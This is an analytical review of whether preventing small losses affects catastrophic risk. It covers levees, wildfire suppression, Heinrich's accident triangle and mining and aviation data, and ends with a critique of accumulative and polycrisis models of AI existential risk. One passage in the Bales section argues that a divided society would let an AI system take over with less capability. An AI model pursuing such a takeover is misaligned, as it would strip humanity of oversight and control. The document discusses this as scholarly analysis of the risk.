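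The Jamuna River, also in Bangladesh, allows a more systematic comparison because it has had a levee on its west bank since the 1960s but none on its east bank. Ferdous and colleagues found that one protected district on the west bank had 1,730 people per square kilometre, and that its density had grown by 22 people per square kilometre a year over about 30 years. An unprotected district on the east bank had 1,100 people per square kilometre, and its density had grown by 10 a year.

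In 2017 the river reached a record height. The flood covered 59 per cent of the protected area and 55 per cent of the unprotected area. It killed about 3 people per 100,000 in the protected rural area and 1 per 100,000 in the unprotected one. In the two towns studied, the death rate was 2 per 100,000 behind the stronger levee and 1 per 100,000 behind the weaker one.

The difference in death rates is based on very few deaths. The protected rural area had about 111,000 inhabitants and the unprotected one about 146,000, so the rates correspond to roughly three deaths in the protected area and one or two in the unprotected area. A single capsized boat could have reversed the result, and Ferdous and colleagues urge caution.

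The population figures are better evidence, though people may have moved to the west bank for other reasons. Sirajganj and Gaibandha grew at similar rates before the levee existed, and Sirajganj, which got the stronger protection, later grew faster. But the government may have reinforced the levee at Sirajganj partly because the town was already important.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

PreventionWeb puts the general problem in terms of two floods. Protecting a floodplain against a 1-in-20-year flood may encourage development that increases the risk from a 1-in-200-year flood. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frequent flood would cause $10 million of damage and the rare one $40 million. In any year the first has a 5 per cent chance of happening and the second a 0.5 per cent chance. If these are the only floods, the average annual loss without a levee is

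$$0.05 \times 10 + 0.005 \times 40 = 0.7 \text{ million dollars.}$$

A levee that stops only the frequent flood changes the losses as follows.

| Case | Frequent flood ($ million) | Rare flood ($ million) | Average per year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 10 | 40 | 0.7 |
| Levee, no new building | 0 | 40 | 0.2 |
| Levee, three times as much to lose | 0 | 120 | 0.6 |
| Levee, four times as much to lose | 0 | 160 | 0.8 |

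In the third case the levee lowers the average loss and triples the worst one. A government that wants to reduce average losses would have reason to build it, while one that mainly fears a catastrophe might not. The average loss rises above its original level only if new building multiplies the rare flood's damage by more than 3.5. If $p_f L_f$ is the average annual loss from the frequent flood before the levee, and $p_r L_r$ the average annual loss from the rare one, the break-even multiple is

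$$k = 1 + \frac{p_f L_f}{p_r L_r} = 1 + \frac{0.5}{0.2} = 3.5.$$

In the example, the levee causes all the new building. If the town would have grown anyway, the levee accounts for only part of the increase in the worst-case loss. The new houses and businesses also have value that a count of flood losses leaves out.

According to UC Davis, researchers there and elsewhere estimated that the Sny Island levee system on the Mississippi prevents about $51 million of flood damage a year, mostly to farming. But up to a third of the homes behind the levees had a higher risk of flood damage than they would have had without them, because a levee failure is so destructive. The levees also raise the water elsewhere, by up to 8 feet in Hannibal, Missouri. So a levee can increase the risk to some homes even if nobody builds anything new.

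Land-use rules could in principle keep a town in the second row of the table, where the levee stops frequent floods and rare floods do no more damage than before. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* reports that levees in the United States made people treat floodplains as more habitable than other land, and suggests that laws and regulations may have gradually reversed this effect. Miyuki Hino, a professor of urban planning who worked on two studies of American floodplains, calls avoiding floodplain development "doable" in Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024).

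Safety rules can move risk as well as reduce it. Flood maps mark the areas at highest risk, and building just outside them is cheaper because the strict rules don't apply there. Researchers who studied more than 2,300 US counties concluded that this concentrates development just outside the high-risk zones, where floods can still reach, according to North Carolina State University. PreventionWeb's *Flood-risk classifications can drive risky development* reports that 24 per cent of development in the study was within 250 metres of a high-risk zone. That figure alone doesn't prove that the maps caused the clustering, since many American towns grew up along rivers and would have many buildings near a flood zone anyway.

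### Fire suppression

Putting out small wildfires can make later ones worse even if nobody moves into the forest. In dry pine forests, frequent mild fires burn dead wood and young trees but leave most of the large trees alive. If people put these fires out, fuel builds up, and a later fire can climb into the treetops and kill most of the trees.

Tree rings record this change in the Jemez Mountains of New Mexico. A mild fire leaves a scar on a tree that survives it, so researchers can count the fires. Wion, Stevens and colleagues (2026) used scarred trees from 110 sites in *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries*. They found that a large fire burned about every three years between 1508 and 1899, with no gap longer than 12 years. These fires covered large areas but were mild. Then no significant fire burned for 78 years. Since 1995, severe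 fires have killed most or all of the trees on about 61,000 of the landscape's 240,000 hectares.

Wion and colleagues also tested whether fires as severe as the recent ones could have happened earlier without leaving a trace. They repeatedly placed the recent patches of severe fire at random on the map. No arrangement left all the scarred trees standing, so earlier fires on this scale would have destroyed part of the record that survives.

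The comparison cannot isolate the effect of firefighting because livestock also ate the grass that used to carry mild fires, settlers ended Indigenous burning, and the climate has warmed. The result also doesn't apply to every forest. Lodgepole pine and some high-elevation forests have always had severe fires and can recover from them.

*Low-intensity fires mitigate the risk of high-intensity wildfires in California's forests* (Wu, Sverdrup and colleagues, 2023) tests more directly whether mild fires protect a forest. It uses satellite data to compare places that had recently burned at low intensity with unburned places that had similar vegetation, weather and fire history. In conifer forests, the burned places were 64 per cent less likely to have a high-intensity fire the following year, and some protection lasted at least six years. The risk of a fire of any intensity was only 16 per cent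 lower. The mild fires therefore seem to have protected forests more by making later fires less intense than by preventing them.

Suppression also leaves mostly the intense fires to burn, because crews can put out mild fires fairly easily but can do little about the most intense ones. In *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) simulated the same fires with different levels of suppression. Maximum suppression raised average severity by the same amount as 102 years of drying under climate change. The largest 1 per cent of fires then accounted for 91 per cent of the burned area, compared with 4 per cent without suppression.

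Much of the increase in severity in these numbers comes from suppression removing mild fires, rather than causing more severe ones. If a forest has 90 mild fires and 10 severe ones, and crews put out 80 of the mild ones, the severe share rises from 10 to 50 per cent while the number of severe fires stays at 10. The simulation left out the fuel that builds up because of suppression, which could raise the number of severe fires. Suppression also reduced the total area burned. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* simulated Mediterranean landscapes, where strong active suppression cut the burned area by up to about 89 per cent.

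Not everyone accepts that a lack of fire makes later fires more severe. In *Is Wildfire Suppression in Giant Sequoia Groves a Problem, a Solution, or Neither?* (2026), Hanson, of the environmental advocacy group Earth Island Institute, studied sequoia groves that burned in a single large fire in 2021. He sorted the land into eight groups by time since the previous fire and found no significant correlation between that time and the share that burned severely.

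With only eight groups, the test could easily miss a real effect. When Hanson's figures are weighted by area, about 12 per cent of the land that had burned in the previous 20 years burned severely, compared with about 25 per cent of the rest. This suggests protection. However, the 20-year cut-off is one of several possible, and one group with an unusually high share accounts for much of the difference. *Novel wildfire regimes under climate change and human activity*, a review of the wider research, notes that long-term monitoring of suppression's effects is still rare. The fuel mechanism has good support in dry conifer forests, but its strength elsewhere is less certain.

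### When preventing small losses changes the large risk

The effect of preventing small losses on catastrophic risk depends on how people prevent them. The risk falls if the measure also works in a large event. For example, after the flood of 2000, Vietnam moved 200,000 households to protected ground, which can keep them out of both small and large floods. The risk also falls if the small events could have grown into large ones, or if they were using up savings that families would need after a catastrophe.

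The risk of a large disaster stays about the same if a protective measure works only against small events and nothing else changes. One example would be a levee with a strict ban on new building behind it, as long as residents stay prepared and the levee doesn't make a large flood more destructive. Another would be better pumps in Dhaka, which wouldn't change the earthquake risk.

Protection raises the risk only if a large event can get past it and do more damage than it would have done without the protection. The damage is usually greater because something has built up while the small events were absent, such as houses behind a levee, dead wood in a forest or inexperience among residents. Protecting against larger events helps, but it may not remove the problem. If a levee failed once in 2,000 years instead of once in 200, but had ten times as much property behind it, the average loss from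 failures would be the same and the worst flood would cost ten times as much.

Risk can build up for decades while the protection appears to work. In the Jemez Mountains, a record of fire damage would have looked reassuring for most of the twentieth century. Measuring the fuel on the forest floor would have given a better warning. Similarly, counting the houses behind a levee would give a better warning than a record of flood damage.

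## Whether minor incidents and major accidents have the same causes

Researchers can use industrial safety records to answer some questions that disaster records leave unanswered. A mine or railway has many small accidents and a few fatal ones under the same management, often with the same equipment. Researchers can therefore check whether sites with more small accidents go on to have more deaths. The UN and Colombian work on disasters lacks this kind of test. Researchers can also compare the causes of small and large accidents directly.

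### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich, who had worked mainly in insurance, published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He analysed about 50,000 incidents and concluded that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none (Yorio and Moore, 2018, *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*). Safety managers still draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich thought companies paid too much attention to major injuries, and he wanted them to act on the accidents that hurt nobody, now called near misses.

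Heinrich also claimed that major, minor and no-injury accidents have the same causes. This claim, the common cause hypothesis, is separate from the ratio. Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, argues that researchers have often confused the two and that nobody before her had tested the hypothesis properly.

If both claims were true, prevention would be simple. Any accident would have a 1 in 330 chance of causing a major injury, so preventing 330 accidents of any kind would prevent about one major injury.

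But the ratio of minor accidents to deaths can be stable even when they have different causes. Suppose a warehouse has 200 minor accidents a year with hand tools, 100 with forklifts, and one death, always from a forklift. The ratio is 300 to 1 every year. If the manager halves the tool accidents by buying safer tools, minor accidents fall by a third but the deaths continue. Minor and fatal accidents can also share a cause without a stable ratio. Tiredness may cause drivers to scrape bumpers and to have fatal crashes, but a car park will have far more scrapes per death than a motorway.

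Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his data are no longer available. According to Wright, even Heinrich's book eventually abandoned the common cause idea. The last edition, published in 1980 and credited to Heinrich and two co-authors, rejects the idea because it mixes up what makes accidents frequent with what makes them severe.

### Small accidents and later deaths in American mines

Yorio and Moore tested whether minor incidents predict deaths at the same site. They used US government records for 27,446 mines between 2000 and 2012, which included 668 cases of a mine having at least one death in a year. They compared the number of incidents at each mine in one year with whether anyone died there the next year.

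The table shows how much one more incident of each type multiplied the odds of a death the following year. Because deaths are rare, the probability of a death rose by almost the same factor.

| Incident in the previous year | Unadjusted | Adjusted for hours worked and other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted working days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
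| Injury that needed only medical treatment | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Much of the unadjusted effect comes from mine size. A mine with 1,000 workers has more accidents of every kind, including fatal ones, than a mine with five. Mines where someone died had averaged 5.48 injuries with lost or restricted days the year before, about ten times as many as other mines, but only about twice as many per hour worked. The difference in near misses was more robust to this adjustment, with almost seven times as many per hour worked at mines where someone died.

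Adjusting for hours may also hide part of a real effect, since larger mines have more minor incidents and more deaths. Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020) therefore treat the two columns as upper and lower bounds in *Heinrich Revisited*, which presents the same results for the mining industry.

Yorio and Moore found no fixed ratio between minor and serious incidents. They do estimate that about 83 near misses have the same effect as one permanently disabling injury, apparently by dividing 6.63 by 0.08. But odds ratios multiply in this kind of model, so the number of near misses $n$ has to satisfy

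$$1.08^n = 6.63, \quad \text{so} \quad n = \frac{\ln 6.63}{\ln 1.08} \approx 25.$$

With the adjusted figures, the answer is about 16.

The effects form a triangle, growing steadily with severity, under some ways of classing severity but not others. Under the government's categories, injuries that needed only medical treatment predicted deaths slightly better than injuries that cost working days, the reverse of what a triangle requires. When Yorio and Moore instead grouped mines by the total number of days lost or restricted, the effect grew with severity. Compared with mines that lost no days, those that lost more than 100 had 17.34 times the odds of a death the next year, or 2.69 times after adjusting for hours worked. Mines that lost 1 to 16 days had no higher odds after the adjustment. However, Yorio and Moore chose these groups after trying several and looking for the points where the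 effect changed, which makes the steady pattern less surprising.

The models also do not account for the type of mine. Sand and gravel operations, most of which are open pits, made up 46 per cent of the sample. About three quarters of the near misses were falls of rock from a roof or a working face, and open pits have no roof. Near misses may therefore predict deaths partly because they occur mostly in underground mines, which are more dangerous anyway.

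In Moore and colleagues' list, the recorded causes of the incidents differ a great deal by severity. The table gives the share of each type of incident attributed to each cause, with a dash where a cause was not among the ten most common.

| Cause | Deaths (%) | Injuries with lost or restricted days (%) | Near misses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors | 28.9 | 10.0 | 0.4 |
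| Machinery | 18.8 | 11.3 | – |
| Slip or fall | 9.8 | 24.7 | – |
| Roof fall | 8.8 | 3.4 | 73.2 |
| Handling material | – | 33.7 | – |

Handling material caused a third of the injuries that led to lost or restricted workdays, but at most 1.3 per cent of the deaths. If mines halved their handling injuries, the total number of injuries with lost or restricted days would fall by about a sixth, but this would prevent fewer than 1 in 100 deaths. Roof falls dominate the near misses largely because US mines have to report an unplanned roof fall even if it injures nobody, but don't have to report a truck that narrowly misses a miner.

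Minor and fatal accidents could still share underlying causes. A mine that trains its workers badly may have more back injuries and more fatal truck accidents. Yorio and Moore did not test for shared causes, but their results are compatible with them. Lifting equipment, like the pumps in Dhaka, would then prevent small losses without removing the shared cause.

Yorio and Moore conclude that reducing minor incidents should reduce deaths, though by an unknown proportion. Their data support using minor incidents to identify dangerous mines. To find out whether preventing minor incidents also prevents deaths, researchers would have to study mines that reduced their minor incidents and check how they did it.

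### Causes of near misses on railways and in aviation

Wright directly compared the causes of 240 incidents at one UK railway company. Some killed or injured people, some caused damage and others were near misses. She coded the causes of each incident from a list of 21, which ranged from drivers' errors to weaknesses in training, and recorded 750 causes in all. Only three differed significantly in frequency between the levels of severity: knowledge-based errors, training and procedures. Wright calls this "qualified support" for the common cause hypothesis. She and Tjerk van der Schaaf published the railway test in a journal in 2004.

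A sample of 240 incidents could easily be too small to show real differences. If each of the three groups had 80 incidents, and a cause was present in 5 per cent of near misses and 10 per cent of injuries, the study would be comparing 4 cases with 8, a gap that often arises by chance. The reports also came from two sources, management and a voluntary reporting system. Investigators in a formal inquiry into an injury may look for faults in training that a driver reporting a near miss would never mention, so some of the differences Wright found may reflect how the incidents were reported rather than what caused them.

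Dutch data on trains that passed a red signal also support the hypothesis. Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses. Shared causes are especially plausible here because, once a train has passed a red signal, a collision may depend mostly on whether another train is in the way.

The aviation evidence is thinner. In *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses* (2020), Thoroman, Salmon and Goode analysed 16 French reports of serious near misses. They used AcciMap, a method for diagramming the factors behind an event at every level, from equipment and crew up to regulators. They found that the factors contributing to the incidents and those protecting against harm were similar in number and came from similar levels, and they count this as support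 for the hypothesis. But the sample contained no accidents to compare with the near misses. Thoroman and colleagues also suggest that accidents and near misses may differ in how the factors affect one another, even if the factors are the same. For example, a tired pilot and an alert co-pilot might be present in both cases, but the co-pilot prevents the accident only if the pilot listens.

### Opposite trends in Finland and among airlines

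In a literature review, *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, Dekker and Pitzer (2015) argue that the common cause hypothesis has little or no empirical support. One of their main examples is a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991. They report a correlation of −0.82 between incident rates and deaths, and take it to mean that construction sites with fewer reported incidents had higher death rates.

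The original study, Saloniemi and Oksanen's *Accidents and Fatal Accidents* (1998), used figures for whole industries over the 15 years, not for individual construction sites. The inverse relationship was statistically significant only in construction, where the industry's death rate tended to be high when its rate of non-fatal accidents was low. The sites with the most minor accidents could still have had the most deaths in every one of those years.

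Saloniemi and Oksanen also found that the death rate in construction rose when building work declined. A slump might change the kind of work builders do, or make injured workers afraid that reporting an accident will lose them their jobs. Either could push fatal and non-fatal accident rates in opposite directions. Saloniemi and Oksanen think their results support the view that different types of accident have different causes, but they warn that non-fatal figures also depend on how accident statistics are produced.

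Dekker and Pitzer also write that passengers face a higher risk of death on airlines that report fewer incidents. This claim seems to come from *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), in which Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared the records of major US jet carriers from January 1990 to March 1996. They measured the risk of dying on a randomly chosen flight, so a crash that killed a fifth of the passengers counted as 0.2 of a crash that killed everyone. The correlation between this risk and a carrier's rate of non-fatal events was −0.10 for incidents, −0.29 for accidents and −0.34 for serious accidents.

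These figures do compare airlines, but fatal crashes are so rare that the differences in death risk may be due to chance. The long-established national carriers flew 44.7 million domestic flights between 1987 and 1996, and passengers died in 15 accidents. USAir had the worst record, but Barnett and Wang calculated that even if all the carriers had been equally safe, there was an 11 per cent chance that one of them would have had as large a share of the losses. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the other carriers' combined risk.

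If airlines' death rates differ mainly by luck, their incident rates cannot predict them well, and weak correlations in either direction are unsurprising. Even with ten airlines, a correlation would need to be stronger than about 0.63, positive or negative, to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. So the airline study is weak evidence that minor and fatal accidents have separate causes, and no evidence that reporting fewer incidents makes an airline more dangerous.

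Barnett and Wang conclude, more modestly, that non-fatal events are a poor measure of the current risk of death. Longer-term trends support them. Barnett (2007) notes in *Measure for Measure* that accidents on US domestic jets more than doubled between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while accidents that killed more than half of the passengers fell by a factor of eight. Across the years from 1987 to 2006, he also found that the correlation between the total accident rate and the risk of death was −0.13 when he measured accidents per flight hour and −0.18 when he measured them per departure.

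The total includes very different events. In 1983 an Air Canada jet ran out of fuel at cruising altitude, and its pilots landed on an abandoned airstrip in Manitoba with only minor injuries. This counts as one accident, as does a crash that kills everyone on board. The Air Canada accident exposed a dangerous failure in fuelling the aircraft, but it also showed that the crew could cope with such a failure.

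### When reported incidents point the wrong way

Companies and governments can count only the incidents that somebody reports. Two invented sites of equal size show how much this can matter.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Share reported | 90% | 20% |
| Reported incidents | 90 | 40 |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

Both sites have 100 minor incidents per death, so Heinrich's ratio is the same at each. Site B is twice as dangerous as site A, but its reported incidents make it look less than half as dangerous. An inspector who chose the site with more reports would visit the safer one. Site B would look worse than site A only if its workers reported more than 45 per cent of their incidents.

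Differences in reporting can be much larger than this. Lim, Yoon and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship between Free Press and Under-Reporting of Non-Fatal Occupational Injuries*, compared official injury figures from 39 countries for 2015. Kyrgyzstan reported 26 injuries per 100,000 workers, and about one in six was fatal, compared with about one in 1,900 in the United Kingdom. By these figures, British workers had roughly thirty times the reported injury rate of Kyrgyz workers but only a tenth of the death rate. Accidents in Kyrgyzstan are very unlikely to be 300 times as deadly. Lim and colleagues argue that deaths are much harder to hide than injuries.

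Across the 39 countries, the rates of fatal injuries and of all reported injuries were not correlated. Countries with less press freedom reported fewer injuries but more deaths. After adjusting for national income, health spending and several other factors, Lim and colleagues found that only press freedom was still associated with the number of deaths per reported injury. They suggest that workers find it harder to make injuries public where the press is not free. Underreporting may also help explain why South Korea has a relatively high rate of fatal injuries and a low rate of non-fatal ones. *Topic Modeling of Social Networking Service Data on Occupational Accidents in Korea* suggests that some workers may not report injuries because they fear reprisals or stigma.

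Under-reporting could help explain the negative correlations in Finland and among airlines. It could also mean that the mining study understates the link between minor incidents and deaths, if a larger share of injuries goes unreported at the more dangerous mines. Databases of AI incidents can have the same problem, as can any count that depends on people choosing to report.

### Low injury rates before Texas City and Macondo

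In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Before the accident, BP's refining business had been improving its record on personal injuries. The Baker Panel, which later investigated BP's US refineries, concluded that the injury data had helped to create "a false sense of confidence" because the company mistook the improvement for a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

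The 2010 blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people. According to Dekker and Pitzer, it followed six years of work that was supposedly free of injuries and incidents. Two years before the blowout, BP had warned that it had "too many risk processes" and that they had become too cumbersome to manage effectively.

Slips and explosions have different causes and need different controls. Handrails, dry floors and good boots prevent people from falling, but they don't control the pressure in a well. To prevent a blowout, the crew has to check that the cement has sealed the well, notice when more fluid comes out than goes in, and have equipment that can close the well in an emergency. A rig could go years without anyone spraining an ankle while one of these blowout controls was failing.

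Treating low injury rates as proof of safety may also do some harm. *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) cites the sociologist Andrew Hopkins's argument that companies tend to neglect whatever they don't measure. A company that rewards managers for fewer lost-time injuries may get fewer of them but pay less attention to corroded pipes. It may also get fewer reports of the injuries that do happen.

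But Texas City and Macondo are famous because they exploded. A plant with few injuries and no explosion attracts no inquiry, so these cases cannot show how often a good injury record goes with a high risk of catastrophe. Elliott and colleagues compared the injury and illness rates of 1,086 US chemical facilities with the accidents those facilities reported to the Environmental Protection Agency between 1996 and 2000. After adjusting for how dangerous each site's chemicals were and how much of them it stored, they found only weak evidence that facilities with lower injury and illness rates had fewer major accidents.

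This is better evidence than the Finnish study because it compares individual sites. It also fits the mining results better than it first appears. After adjustment for hours worked, ordinary injuries in mines predicted later deaths little or not at all, while near misses such as roof falls still predicted them to some extent.

### What makes a minor incident informative

A minor incident is most useful as a warning if it involves the same source of energy as the major accident. Heavy trucks can kill people, so a truck that rolls a few metres without its brakes on is worth investigating even if it hits nobody. A worker who strains his back lifting a box is hurt more, but investigators would learn little about the trucks from his injury. In a chemical plant, the energy that could cause an explosion is in the pressure, heat and chemicals inside the equipment, so a small leak from a pipe is a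 better warning than a fall on the stairs.

The incident should also involve the failure of a barrier that would have to fail in the major accident. When a train passes a red signal, one of the main protections against a collision has failed. But the driver may have braked late and stopped a few metres beyond the signal, or may not have noticed it at all. If there is a second barrier, such as an automatic brake, investigators also need to know whether it worked. One incident in which the brake failed and the line happened to be empty is more worrying than ten in which the brake worked.

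Incidents that share both features with major accidents can still mislead if people report them selectively. Automatic records help. A signalling system can log every train that passes a red signal, whereas a driver who briefly falls asleep and wakes in time to stop has to decide whether to tell anyone.

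## The argument that AI harms accumulate into a catastrophe

There has been no AI catastrophe to study, so researchers who think everyday AI harms lead to one have to argue from scenarios and models. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has set out the argument in detail, and several later papers build on it or criticise it.

### The decisive and accumulative hypotheses

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that most earlier writing on the subject assumes a decisive hypothesis. On this view, a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Her main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. To do this, it stops people from switching it off and takes the resources they need to live. She also cites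 the philosopher Toby Ord, who says that by a catastrophe he means a "single decisive event rather than any combination of events that is bad in sum".

Kasirzadeh's alternative is the accumulative hypothesis. Her argument for it has roughly six steps:

1. Many different AI systems cause local disruptions, such as job losses, cyberattacks or false news.
2. The disruptions spread through the links between the economy, politics and the military.
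3. They make one another worse.
4. Society becomes less able to correct itself, so its resilience falls.
5. A trigger that a healthier society would have survived then causes failures in many systems at once.
6. Society never recovers.

Surveillance is one of her examples of the third step. Governments watch their citizens more closely, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions.

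The fourth and fifth steps add a breaking point to the erosion claim. Erosion can then determine whether a long power cut causes a bad month or a collapse, so catastrophe becomes more likely even if long power cuts do not become more common.

Like a decisive catastrophe, an accumulative collapse has a decisive moment, when the trigger comes and society can no longer recover, so it might count as a catastrophe even in Ord's sense. But under the accumulative hypothesis, the outcome depends almost entirely on how healthy society was before that moment, which hardly matters under the decisive hypothesis.

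Kasirzadeh's hypothesis about how social harms from AI contribute to a collapse covers only "critically significant" risks, and she notes that some others have no existential implications. But she gives no test for telling the two kinds apart. Someone who accepted her argument would still not know whether preventing biased hiring, for example, would make a collapse less likely.

### The 2040 scenario

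Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment about the year 2040. She calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", after the harms it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement.

In her 2040 scenario, AI assistants and internet-connected devices are part of almost all of daily life. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, and networks of hijacked devices can attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Both democratic and authoritarian governments watch their citizens constantly, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's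 wealth.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. The already unstable financial markets collapse, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order easily. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail. Governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

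The scenario shows how the steps could fit together, but it isn't evidence that they will. It also illustrates the hypothesis awkwardly. Kasirzadeh writes that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a fragile society, yet her trigger is a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, which could kill many people in a healthy society too. To see how much the earlier harms contributed, we would have to imagine the same attack without them. Those harms are also much worse than most everyday AI harms today, since losing 40 per cent of jobs would be an enormous shock in itself.

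The attack also seems to share a cause with some of the smaller harms, since insecure devices make both small and large cyberattacks possible. Better device security might therefore prevent this collapse even if nobody did anything about jobs or surveillance.

### A simple model of resilience

A model with invented numbers can show what the argument requires. Suppose that society's resilience starts at 100 points. AI harms remove 3 points a month, and repair restores 2. Repair here means anything that rebuilds resilience, such as retraining workers or fixing security holes. If $h$ is the monthly harm and $r$ the monthly repair, and repair is no greater than harm, resilience after $t$ months is

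$$R_t = 100 - (h - r)\,t.$$

Society collapses if a shock exceeds its resilience at the time. The table shows what happens if the shock comes after 40 months.

| Case | Harm per month | Repair per month | Resilience after 40 months | Shock of 70 | Shock of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair falls behind | 3 | 2 | 60 | Collapses | Collapses |
| Repair keeps up | 3 | 3 | 100 | Survives | Collapses |
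| 10 per cent less harm | 2.7 | 2 | 72 | Survives | Collapses |

The accumulative argument holds only if harm outpaces repair, because otherwise resilience doesn't fall. The shock also has to be of a size where resilience changes the outcome. A shock of 70 breaks the weakened society but not the healthy one, while a shock of 500 breaks both and a shock of 20 breaks neither. In effect, the decisive hypothesis is that a superintelligent system would be like the shock of 500, or like the tsunami at Callao.

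When harm and repair nearly balance, a small change in either has a large effect on how fast resilience changes. In the third row, 10 per cent less harm slows the decline by 30 per cent. Resilience still falls to 70, but after about 43 months instead of 30, so the reduction prevents a collapse only if the shock comes between those two dates.

The model represents resilience as a single number, although a country's resilience can differ from one hazard to another, as it does in Bangladesh. Distrust of the news, for example, might weaken a country's response to a pandemic but have little effect on how quickly engineers can restart a power station.

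### Harms that weaken the response to other harms

Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, develops a related argument in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025). A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact. Bales breaks the argument into three claims: AI will cause several different harms, these will interact to do much more damage than they would separately, and the result will cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. He argues only that this is plausible enough to deserve more study, not that it is likely.

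Bales assumes a world in which the decisive hypothesis would not apply. No single actor dominates, change is slow enough for people to keep up, and no AI agent has boundless goals like those of the paperclip maker. He thinks some harms could still leave society less able to deal with others, and he describes four ways this might happen.

Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state. Bales draws on accounts of past societies in which inequality produced people who wanted to join the elite, couldn't, and tried to overthrow it. Responding to constant attacks could also use up money and staff, as Covid used up most of the spare capacity in British hospitals at its peaks. Rich people, protected by private hospitals and gated communities, might have little reason to use their power to fix problems that hardly affect them. Disinformation could make it harder for people to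 agree on what the problems are.

In the simple model, harm and repair are independent. Bales's four mechanisms link them. For example, a government that spends its time responding to cyberattacks has less time for retraining workers. If he is right, a decline could speed up.

Unlike Kasirzadeh's collapse, a polycrisis doesn't need a trigger. A few governments or companies could gain extreme power and keep it, or competing organisations could hand over so many decisions to AI that people no longer control where society is going.

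Bales also argues that a polycrisis would make it easier for an AI system to take over. If power were already concentrated, or in the hands of AI systems, the system would have less left to seize, and a divided society would be slower to recognise the danger and stop it. The system could then succeed with less capability than it would need today. This gives people who worry mainly about a takeover a reason to care about everyday harms, unless they expect the system to be so capable that the state of society makes no difference.

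But Bales deliberately concentrates on cases where AI's harms outweigh its benefits. For example, he sets aside the possibility that AI will help people who defend computer systems more than it helps attackers. That is reasonable in a study of how things could go wrong, but it means the paper cannot show whether harms will build up faster than people can repair them. He also notes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far.

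### The UN survey of hazards that could escalate

The UN disaster office and the International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations, have studied a similar question in disaster research. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) asked experts which of the 302 hazards on an official list could escalate into a global catastrophe. From 254 responses, they identified the ten hazards on which the experts agreed most, including deadly pandemics, nuclear weapons, international armed conflict, the disruption of infrastructure and attacks on internet-connected devices. AI wasn't on the list, but respondents named it and climate change as important omissions.

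Stauffer and colleagues say that AI could make other hazards worse, for instance by helping people engineer pathogens or by raising tensions between countries. They also find that hazards with escalation potential tend to erode trust and cooperation, and to overwhelm a society's capacity to respond and recover. Kasirzadeh and Bales describe something similar.

The survey is weak evidence for the accumulative hypothesis, though. It records opinions, sometimes from only a few experts. For international armed conflict, 26 experts gave a view, and all of them thought it could escalate. Experts were split on flash floods, which are among the most typical extensive hazards; 38 thought they could escalate and 39 did not. The experts also judged hazards one at a time, so their answers don't show whether many small harms could add up to a catastrophe.

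In their report, Stauffer and colleagues want governments to concentrate on the hazards with the greatest potential to escalate, because ordinary risk assessments give priority to the most likely and frequent events. This advice also weighs against a general effort to reduce small losses. Applied to AI, it would favour preventing attacks on power grids over preventing common but minor harms such as bad restaurant recommendations.

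### Whether a collapse would be permanent

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before, and humanity survived and recovered. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected than any past civilisation. Covid, for example, began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere.

This is a good reason to think that a collapse could spread around the world, but it doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent. Covid disrupted most of the world at once, and most of it recovered. Stauffer and colleagues estimate that Covid killed 6 to 20 million people, around 0.1 per cent of the global population. A global catastrophe, as they define it, would kill about a hundred times that share, and even then humanity could recover. The connections that spread a crisis also carry vaccines, spare parts and food aid. But if every region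 collapsed together, none would be left to help the others.

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) has a similar gap. It uses Kasirzadeh's hypothesis to argue that declining shared prosperity could lead to "catastrophic transitions", and compares the danger with the Industrial Revolution. But the Industrial Revolution did not end in an unrecoverable collapse, despite the misery and unrest it caused.

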